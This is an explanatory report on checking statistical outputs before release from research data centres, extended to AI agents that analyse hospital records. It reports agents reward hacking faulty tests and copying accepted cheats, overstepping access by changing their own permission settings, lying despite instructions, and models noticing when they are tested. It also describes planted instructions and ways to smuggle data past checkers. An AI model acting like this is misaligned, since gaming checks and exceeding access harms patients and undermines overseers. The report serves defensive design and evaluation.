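With a fixed format, the second agent would receive only ward names from a list and numbers within a set range, which leave no room for an instruction. If it has to read free text, it should not be able to access patients' records or send the email. A planted instruction could still distort the draft, so the person who sends the email should check the draft against the original table.

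## Measuring how much a check misses

Fixed formats and rounding reduce the number of harmful outputs that reach a checker, but some still will, and the checker will miss some of those. An operator can't rely on complaints to count the misses. Somebody who recognises a neighbour in a published table has little reason to tell the data centre, and the neighbour may never hear about it, so the checker gets no sign of the mistake. UK Biobank learned that its data were for sale only because a stranger sent an email.

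The complaints a centre gets are mostly about refusals. According to *My output has been withheld, but a similar output was released*, a help page from the Dutch statistical office (CBS), checkers may sometimes judge similar outputs differently, and a researcher who disagrees with a refusal can send an explanation. Because nobody appeals against an approval, a centre rarely hears that it has missed something, though it does hear when it has been too cautious.

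Nobody seems to have published a miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that get through, for the checkers at a working research data centre. Neither the Virtual Microdata Laboratory's record nor the SACRO report by Smith and colleagues includes one. Routine statistics don't provide one either. Green and colleagues say that the number of requests a centre handles is easy to count but of limited value, and they find little evidence or agreement on what to measure instead. The UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023), a workshop proposal by British practitioners, describes manual checking as prone to errors but doesn't estimate how many.

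### Planting faulty outputs

The most direct way to measure misses is to submit outputs with known faults and count how many the checkers approve. A centre could invent patient records and use them to produce a table that differs by one patient from last week's, an average that covers two people, and a saturated regression. Because the patients don't exist, approving these outputs harms nobody. The checkers shouldn't know which requests are planted, but a colleague must, to keep the invented results out of any paper.

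Exams, such as the one the Bennett Institute sets for new OpenSAFELY checkers, can also measure how much checkers miss, but people in an exam know they are being tested. Planted outputs measure how the same people perform during routine work, when they have a backlog of requests.

Researchers do badly on such exercises without practice. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers explore artificial data about Japanese pupils, then submit code to run on the real records. Before a trial of the system, 17 researchers each judged three example outputs, and 47% of their answers were right.

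Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose a check catches all 300 planted outputs. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

For a miss rate of 1%, the answer is about 4.9%. So a check that misses one bad output in 100 would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The usual way to express this is that, with 95% confidence, the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no misses, a good approximation is:

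upper limit on the miss rate = 3 ÷ number of planted outputs

Lowering the limit to 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 planted outputs. The limit is also much higher for any particular kind of fault. If 30 of the 300 outputs were saturated regressions, the check could catch all 30 and still miss nearly 10% of saturated regressions in general. If the check had missed 15 of the 300, the best estimate of its miss rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

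### Giving several checkers the same output

Planted outputs contain only the faults that somebody thought of. To find others, a centre can give the same real outputs to several checkers and see where they disagree. The checkers have to record their decisions before they talk to each other, because discussion would spoil the measurement. Safe Researcher Training's course handbook, *Output checking for practitioners* (2024), takes a different approach that works well for teaching. It gives several people the same exercise and encourages them to discuss it, because their reasoning matters more than the decision.

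Green and colleagues recommend that a second checker look only at outputs the first has approved. This saves time, though they warn that the second checker may be over-confident. It also makes the evidence one-sided, because the second checker never sees what the first refused. The centre can count how many of the first checker's misses the second catches, but it can't count the second checker's own misses this way.

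If both check everything independently, the centre can estimate how many bad outputs they both missed. Suppose Ann finds 40 bad outputs in a batch, Ben finds 36, and 32 of these are the same. Ben found 32 of Ann's 40, or 80%. If he is equally good at finding the rest, his 36 are 80% of the total:

40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45

Together they found 44, so they probably missed one. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But the method assumes that Ann and Ben make unrelated mistakes. If the batch also contained 20 saturated regressions that neither of them recognised, none of their counts would change, and the centre would still conclude that they had missed one.

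O'Keefe, Ickowicz and colleagues (2017) formally measured agreement between readers in *Assessing privacy risks in population health publications using a checklist-based approach*. They divided 100 published papers among five readers, who used a checklist to look for privacy risks. The readers flagged 128 of the papers' 566 instances of statistical outputs (22.6%), mostly for small counts. After considering the context, the readers found no substantial actual concern in any of the 128. Their agreement on what to flag was "generally good".

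This is some evidence that people can apply a checklist consistently. It doesn't show how much they missed, because nobody had planted any faults and the readers could all have overlooked the same problem. The papers were also already published, so their authors or a data centre may have removed the worst outputs before publication.

Agreement is hard to interpret when bad outputs are rare. Suppose two checkers each refuse 10 outputs out of 1,000, but never the same ones. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, without ever agreeing on a refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

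κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each refused 1% of outputs at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so these checkers' agreement is no better than chance (kappa is about −0.01).

But kappa can also be very low when checkers are fairly consistent. In *Privacy policies for FDA-authorized or FDA-recognized digital therapeutics*, a study from another field, two people rated 36 policies on ten criteria. On one criterion they agreed 77.8% of the time, yet kappa was zero because both had given nearly every policy the same rating. A centre would learn more from the number of outputs each checker refused and the number they both refused.

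Ito and colleagues describe two cases in which a language model and a human expert disagreed. Researchers could ask the model to review a request before they submitted it, and an expert in disclosure then made the decision. In one case, the model repeatedly rejected an analysis because of small groups, but the expert approved it. In the other, the model approved a table that hid the test scores of small groups but still showed that the least active group had only one pupil. The expert refused it. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and because only one expert reviewed the requests, we don't know what that expert missed.

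### Rare leaks and frequent false alarms

A check can do well on planted outputs and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad, and a check flags 95% of the bad outputs and 2% of the good ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad. The check flags 95 of those and lets 5 escape. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 good outputs, which is 1,998. The share of flags that are right is:

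95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

So fewer than 1 in 20 flagged outputs are actually bad, even though the check sounds accurate. That share depends heavily on how common bad outputs are, which nobody knows for any real centre.

| Bad outputs | Correct flags | False flags | Escapes | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 1,980 | 50 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 5 | 4.5% |
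| 1 in 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 0 or 1 | 0.5% |

A false-flag rate of 2% may be optimistic too. O'Keefe and colleagues' checklist flagged 22.6% of the published papers. If a check flagged good outputs at that rate, the middle row would have about 22,600 false flags, and only 1 flag in 240 would be right.

Someone then has to review the flags. The Bennett Institute says most OpenSAFELY checks take under 30 minutes. At half an hour each, reviewing the 1,998 false flags would take about 1,000 hours.

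The effect on the reviewer's attention is probably worse than the cost. The reviewer sees about 21 harmless outputs for every real problem, so approving everything without looking would be right more than 95% of the time. Suppose boredom makes the reviewer approve 20% of the outputs that the software correctly flagged. That adds 19 escapes to the 5 that the software missed, so the whole process catches 76% of bad outputs instead of 95%. Improving the software until it flagged 99% of bad outputs would prevent only about three of those 24 escapes, while an attentive reviewer would prevent up to 19.

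Planting faulty outputs among the flags also helps here, because it measures the reviewer's miss rate separately from the software's and gives the reviewer more faults to find. Lowering the false-flag rate helps more. At 0.2%, there would be only 200 false flags, and nearly a third of all flags would be right. But making the software more lenient to reach that rate would also make it miss more bad outputs, so the operator has to measure both error rates after every change.

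### Audits, logs and authorised attacks

A data centre can ask another centre to recheck outputs it has already released. This should expose habits that all the first centre's staff share, but a random sample is unlikely to contain any bad outputs. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the check releases 97,907, of which 5 are bad. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Auditors should therefore look mostly at outputs that are more likely to be bad, such as exceptions and tables that only just passed. They should also include some ordinary outputs, in case the centre is wrong about where the risk lies.

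The auditors also need the code and the records, because a falsely labelled figure that fooled the original checker would also fool an auditor who looked only at the figure. In the largest trial of their system, Ito and colleagues did not review the code in detail if the labels made the output clear. They assumed that nobody would use false labels to disguise confidential information in a figure, though they point out that someone could.

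Centres can search their logs for faults that nobody knew about at the time. If a centre discovers that its software lets through averages of copied rows, it can search the past year's scripts for the same trick and count the cases. Green and colleagues advise centres to record every decision, partly so they can review their own effectiveness. Avraam and colleagues also rely on checking DataSHIELD's logs afterwards.

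An authorised attack tests the whole system. The operator copies the environment, adds some invented patients, and asks testers to get those patients' details out by any route. The testers can, for example, split a diagnosis between two tables or encode it in the order of the rows. Searching the outputs for the patient's name would catch only clumsy attempts, so the attack counts as successful if a colleague outside the environment can reconstruct the record from the released outputs alone.

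This also avoids arguments about what counts as a failure, because the colleague outside either knows the invented patient's details or doesn't. Two experts may disagree about whether a planted table is disclosive, since Ritchie says there is no agreed measure of that. The operator could rule out lucky guesses by giving the patient 20 random yes-or-no answers, because somebody would guess them all correctly only about once in a million attempts.

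A successful authorised attack gives the operator a method that worked and the time and number of attempts it took, but not a miss rate. If the testers fail, the operator knows only that these people couldn't get past the check in the time they had.

### Sources that adapt

The 1% bound from 300 planted outputs applies only if future bad outputs resemble the planted ones. That is a fair assumption about honest researchers, who tend to repeat familiar mistakes, but test conditions can still mislead. The SACRO team tested its software extensively before researchers tried it in their own work, and Elizabeth Green, a member of the team, describes a big difference between software in development and software in real use.

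Someone who steers an agent with planted instructions can look for whatever the check misses. Suppose the check misses 5% of attempts at random. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a check misses 5% of bad outputs at random, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts, and about a 95% chance within 59. But misses are seldom random. If the 5% consists of one kind of output that the check never catches, an attacker who discovers it will succeed every time. A test using planted bad outputs would give a miss rate of 5% in both cases.

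Adding another checker may help much less than it seems to. If two checkers each miss 5% of bad outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% (5% of 5%). But if each still misses 5%, and 4% of bad outputs are of a kind that neither can recognise, both will miss just over 4%, even if the rest of their mistakes are unrelated. That is about 16 times as many.

Two checkers built on the same language model could easily have this problem, and giving them different instructions may not help if neither can recognise a disguise. Different models may also share weaknesses, because developers often train them on similar text. In an early version of Ito and colleagues' system, three language models reviewed each request separately, and several of the students testing it said they had relied on the majority vote. If the models share a blind spot, three approvals are only slightly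 stronger evidence than one.

People also share blind spots, so two checkers who took the same course and use the same guide may both fail to recognise a saturated regression. An operator should therefore give every checker the same planted outputs and count how many all of them miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. Checkers that work differently, such as a fixed program, a language model and a person reading the code, are less likely to miss the same outputs.

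A language model used as a checker may also suspect that it is being tested. Newer Claude models did so more often than older ones in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. A model that spots an invented patient might check that output more carefully than it checks real outputs, so planted outputs should look as ordinary as possible. The operator also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because the 300 outputs that the old version caught are weak evidence about the new one.

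## Setting up an output check for AI agents

Some researchers have begun to try AI agents on confidential records. The best-documented case is a test of routine data preparation. Before raw survey files can be analysed, somebody usually has to find the right variables, recode the answers, deal with missing ones and join up several rounds of interviews. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested whether agents could do this using models small enough to run locally, so that no records went to an outside company.

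### Agents that prepare survey data

Nixon and colleagues used Next Steps, a study that has followed people born in England in 1989 and 1990 since they were 14. Experienced researchers had already written code that turns the study's raw files into a clean dataset. The team split this work into 20 tasks, which together create 102 variables, and gave the tasks to agents built on eight models. Each agent received the raw files, descriptions of the variables and detailed instructions. It wrote a script, ran it and fixed the errors. A separate program then compared the agent's dataset with the researchers' dataset, cell by cell.

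The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got right an average of 87.9% of the variables in each task, but it completed only 75% of the tasks without a wrong variable. The scoring was also slightly lenient, because a categorical variable counted as right if 95% of its cells matched. No model ever completed the task on housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey. With brief instructions, even the best model got only 63.1% of the variables it produced right.

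The more worrying mistakes came from weaker models. Ministral 3 14B wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced data that looked normal, but the scripts coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In a regression of income at 32, this changed the coefficient for having paid work at 19 from −£38.64 to £10.60. The best model's data gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions the team tried.

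An output check would have let the wrong coefficient through, because it tests whether a result is safe to release, not whether it is correct. But silent errors can also cause disclosure. If an agent drops patients with a missing value in one run and keeps them in the next, the two versions of the same table will differ by those few patients, and someone could subtract one from the other to learn about them (differencing). This could easily happen, since some models succeeded in one run and failed in another when Nixon and colleagues ran each task three times.

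The team worked with licensed survey data on local computers, not inside a research data centre. In an article for DARE UK, they encourage data centres to offer local models to users. One team member works at UK LLC, whose policy still doesn't allow pre-trained models in.

OpenSAFELY users write their code on dummy data, so an AI tool can help them without seeing any patient's record. A visiting researcher at the Bennett Institute (2026) has spent six months developing and evaluating AI tools for research, partly to help these users write more accurate code.

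### Guidance from data centres

Data centres have published little about agents and, it seems, nothing about how to check an agent's outputs before release. The closest guidance is in the UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026). Researchers who hold survey data on their own computers need written permission before they upload any of it to an online AI tool. A tool that runs entirely on the researcher's machine does not count as online, although the licence still applies. The most sensitive data stay in the Service's SecureLab, where two trained staff check each output and release only final results. Researchers must not run screen capture tools on the computer they use to connect to SecureLab. The guide has no section on agents, but this rule would presumably exclude those that operate a computer by taking screenshots.

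The people who run research computers have not settled on an approach either. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a message to one of their mailing lists, Clapham (2026) described them as split between isolating agents completely, refusing them, and "hope as a strategy".

Research data centres built the Five Safes around people who write whatever code they like. *Agentic AI Security Considerations*, an appendix to a guide on AI workflows, argues that the framework does not fit agents because it assumes that a designer has fixed every step in advance, but the centres' researchers have never worked that way. Agents differ from those researchers in that no centre has vetted them. The appendix's practical advice is still sound. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few tools as possible, and keeping logs that would show any tampering. It also suggests asking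 people to approve only the actions that matter, because reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

### A procedure

An operator such as a hospital could design an output check using data centres' practice and the experiments on agents. No published field trial seems to have tested such a check on agents' results, so we are inferring that the following steps would work together.

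The hospital first has to make sure that outputs leave by only one route. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, every message to it is an output. A filter can reduce what those messages reveal. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that removes or blurs personal details. In a test on 100 tasks in which an agent looked for medical appointments, the filter cut leakage of details from the user's profile from 17.7% to zero. It also cut a simulated attacker's success at re-identification from 64.3% to 23.1%, which is still high. However, it is designed for an agent that shares too much, not one that obeys planted instructions. Running the model inside the secure environment avoids sending these messages to another company.

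Agents also leave notes in memory and send messages to other agents, and Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control for both. The system labels each value from a confidential source, keeps the label on it through later steps, and uses a fixed policy to decide where labelled values may go. Anything an agent writes after reading a record could depend on that record, so the system would soon label nearly all of the agent's text. The simplest policy is then to send everything the agent writes through the airlock.

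Next, the hospital lists the types of output it will release and refuses everything else automatically. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted methods policy* is a precedent. The platform decides which statistical methods to allow partly by how hard their outputs are to check. The hospital might permit counts, averages, medians, regressions and charts of these. A trusted program puts each output into a fixed format.

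Taking a choice away from an agent is safer than checking the choice afterwards. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a database that many customers share, such as a booking system for hotels. The agents had access to several customers' data but were supposed to work for one at a time. In the first design, an agent named the customer it wanted, and the system checked that it was entitled to that customer's data. In 26 of 41 trials with a plausible pretext, agents asked for the wrong customer's data, and they got it every time because they were technically entitled to it. In the second design, the agents' tools had no place to name a customer, so they could not make the request. But the experimenters had left agents able to change the setting that defined their access, and in 12 of 56 trials the agent changed it.

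The hospital should tie the agent's access to the user's login and store the disclosure limits where the agent can't change them. A separate program runs the tests, using the original records.

The results should come from a fresh run of the analysis, in a clean copy of the environment with no network connection and none of the agent's earlier files. This protects against an agent that edits a number after calculating it, but not against a script that has a false number written into it or that puts diagnoses into a column called "length of stay". So for automatic release, the agent should only be able to choose from variables that the hospital has already defined.

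Agents can still help define those variables. An agent writes the preparation code, a person reviews it once, and the hospital freezes the resulting dataset. This uses the skill that Nixon and colleagues measured, and the reviewer may catch a silent error before it affects thousands of outputs. Anything that depends on new preparation code waits until a person has read that code.

If an output fails a test, only a staff member can ask for an exception, and a trained checker decides whether to grant it. The log lists every command, every record the agent opened, and every decision with its reason.

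Release can then happen in stages. The Virtual Microdata Laboratory let researchers take intermediate results back to their own institutions, but they needed a second clearance to publish. Staff still applied the full check at the first stage, because they assumed that any results that left might become public, and occasionally some did. A hospital could start by sending agents' outputs only to staff who are allowed to see the records, while people check every output and compare their decisions with the program's. It could then release one type of output at a time to outsiders. Audits continue after that, with faults planted among the real outputs, and each new version of the model goes back to the first stage.

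| Step | Use with human researchers | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permit listed outputs only | OpenSAFELY, microdata.no | None, so an inference |
| Fix the formats | microdata.no, table servers | None for outputs, so an inference |
| Rerun the code | OpenSAFELY runs all users' code itself | None, so an inference |
| Keep tests and limits out of reach | DataSHIELD | Supported by Baig and colleagues' experiment on access limits |
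| Send exceptions to a person | Most British centres | None, so an inference |
| Keep and read logs | UK Data Service, DataSHIELD | Lee and colleagues' trials, on synthetic records |
| Release in stages | Virtual Microdata Laboratory | None, so an inference |
| Audit | Proposed more often than done | None for disclosure, so an inference |

### Six outputs from one agent

Suppose a regional planning team wants to know why some of a hospital's wards discharge patients later than others. The team has no right to see patients' records. The hospital's agent analyses the records of 6,000 patients on 12 wards and submits six files for checking. The hospital uses a threshold of ten.

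The first file is a regression of length of stay on ward, age, weekend admission and whether the patient was waiting for care at home. All the variables are on the hospital's list, so the agent can't have invented one that singles out a patient. The model has 15 coefficients, which leaves 5,985 residual degrees of freedom. Every category contains at least ten different patients, and the model includes age, so it isn't equivalent to a table of group averages. The program reruns the regression, rounds the coefficients and releases them without involving a person.

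The second is a table of wards by reason for delay. On ward 7, 22 patients were waiting for care at home, 16 for a nursing home and 3 for rehabilitation. The program rejects the table because the count of three is too small. Blanking that cell, or merging two reasons on ward 7 alone, might not hide the figure, because a reader could work it out from the totals for the ward or the hospital. So the program merges nursing homes and rehabilitation on every ward, following an order of merges that the hospital has set in advance. The table now shows 22 patients on ward 7 waiting for care at home and 19 waiting for a nursing home or rehabilitation. It passes the check and is released, as long as no earlier output gives the separate figures.

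The planning team can argue for the original table through a member of the hospital's staff, as a researcher at a data centre might have done. But the team's question is about late discharge in general, and three patients hardly affect the answer.

The third is a graph with a dot for each patient, showing their age and length of stay. The program rejects it because each dot is effectively a cell with one person in it. One dot shows a 97-year-old who stayed for 212 days, whom ward staff or neighbours might recognise. The program instead charts the median stay for each ten-year age group. It leaves out any group with fewer than 20 patients, because there must be at least ten patients on each side of a median. It releases this chart as a plain image, without the underlying data.

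The fourth is a four-page note explaining the findings. It contains no names, but it mentions a retired headteacher who waited seven weeks because of a fire at her care home. No count or threshold would catch that sentence. A trained checker probably would, but could not rule out a hidden message in the wording of the other pages. The note therefore stays inside, where staff who are allowed to see the records can read it. One of them writes half a page for the planning team, using only figures the program has released.

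The fifth is the agent's script. One line excludes four patients by record number, so the script contains confidential information. If the note gives averages without those four patients, a reader could also compare those averages with the released figures. The script therefore stays inside. The planning team loses very little, since it has no records to run the script on. If another hospital wanted the code, a person would have to read it and remove the record numbers first.

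The sixth output is a trained model that predicts how long a patient will stay. The program refuses it because models are not on the list. A model can contain patients' records, and testing one takes a specialist. Nobody asked for this model, but if the planning team does want predictions, the hospital can set up a separate project and plan for the model's release from the beginning, as Crespi-Boixader and colleagues recommend.

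The planning team gets a regression, a table, a chart and half a page of text. A principles-based checker might have released more, such as the cell of three, but would have taken far longer.

### When the agent knows the rules

Fixed rules settled most of these decisions quickly, and they would give the same results for any agent on any day. They also leave nobody for the agent to persuade. The main objection is that a capable agent can satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, for example by copying one patient's row 20 times to pass a minimum count.

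The best evidence on how readily agents do this comes from programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write code that would be marked by a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it produced the wrong answer to pass the test.

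Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. This rose to 44% (30 of 68) when they were given one extra sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that worked in teams, without that sentence or any earlier work to look at, 6% (4 of 68) cheated.

Seeing what other agents did had an even larger effect. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record, which showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

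Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code and the reviewer's decision cheated. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly if they came early. When agents could see one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

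This suggests that agents should not be able to learn from a hospital's airlock how to get past it. A refused output should not stay in a folder or memory that other agents can read, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat would stop it spreading. He recommends accepting work only after it has also passed hidden tests. But hidden limits frustrate honest users, and repeated attempts can reveal them. It is better to base each rule on something the agent can't alter, such as the number of different patients in the original records.

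These results may overstate the problem for disclosure. Vaid's agents couldn't pass the faulty test honestly, whereas an agent with a small cell can usually fix it by merging two groups. But a hospital's agent will sometimes face an impossible task too, such as a request for figures on a ward with only four patients. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

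### What judgement can still do

A trained person can recognise a problem that no rule describes. They would notice the headteacher in the agent's note, for example, or wonder why a script leaves out four patients. A language model may be able to do some of this too. Vaid's reviewer used the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it caught nearly every cheat. But those agents were not trying to hide what they had done, and a disguised leak would be harder to spot.

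A checker who uses judgement can be persuaded. An exception request is an attempt to do that, and agents write persuasive text easily. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated office, agents made false claims about as often when their instructions forbade lying as when they didn't. A checker with three minutes per request can't investigate every claim. If the hospital let agents ask for exceptions, its checker would face more arguments than a checker at any data centre, and would have less reason to believe them.

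The hospital can also reverse a wrong refusal, but not a wrong release. So fixed rules should determine what may leave, and a reviewer should be free to use judgement to stop an output that has passed them. People should also use judgement to write new rules and to grant exceptions that other people have asked for.

Advocates of principles-based checking could fairly object that this gives up its main advantage. A data centre can set a high threshold because researchers can argue for the important results that it blocks. Under this arrangement, an agent's user loses some of those results or waits for them. That matters if the hospital needs to know about a small cluster of infections. But staff who treat those patients can already see the records, so the restriction mostly affects outsiders.

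### Replacing what judgement depends on

Judgement works at a data centre because researchers have training, a reputation, something to lose, and continuing contact with the checkers, and because they know which results matter. An operator who wants to use judgement with agents needs a substitute for each of these.

Reading a training handbook does not ensure that an agent will follow the rules. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the rule in its instructions. Instead of relying on training, the operator can give each version of the model an entrance test of ordinary tasks in which an honest answer would fail the output check. The operator can then count how often the agent reports the problem and how often it finds a way around the check. The people who set the agent's tasks still need the usual training course, because they choose what to ask for and who receives the answer.

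A researcher who wants next month's results quickly has a reason to protect their reputation. An agent has no such motive, but the operator can still keep a record for each version and user. A sudden rise in refused outputs might mean that a new version behaves badly or that somebody has planted an instruction. Each agent needs its own identity, because a shared account would mix their records.

A checker who deals with the same researcher over time can notice repeated requests for the same small group. With agents, the checker should be able to see a log of all related requests from the same user, including those made through different agents, but the operator should clear each agent's memory between tasks. Vaid's experiments give some support for clearing the memory. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with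 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, clearing the memory also removes anything useful the agent has learned about the data.

Sanctions are harder to replace. In one of Vaid's experiments, the shared record showed that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat and that the cheater had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat. An operator can instead stop every copy of a faulty agent at once, which no data centre can do with its researchers. This prevents further harm, but it probably won't deter the next agent.

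Penalties can still deter people and organisations. The UK Data Service can withdraw access from a researcher's whole organisation, and some breaches can lead to a fine or prison. Each agent should therefore have a named person who is responsible for how it is set up. It would be reasonable to hold that person responsible for giving the agent access it did not need or for ignoring a warning in the log. Punishing them for every leak would be unfair, since even a careful user may not foresee an instruction hidden in a patient's notes.

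Finally, an agent may not know which results matter, so the person who asked the question should choose the exceptions, and the operator should limit their number. If 200 users each requested two exceptions a week, and each request took a checker 15 minutes, the checking would take 100 hours a week, or about three full-time staff. Users will probably have their agents write the requests, so the checker should ignore how well a request is written and ask who needs the figure, what decision depends on it, and who could recognise the patients. A trusted program should supply the counts.
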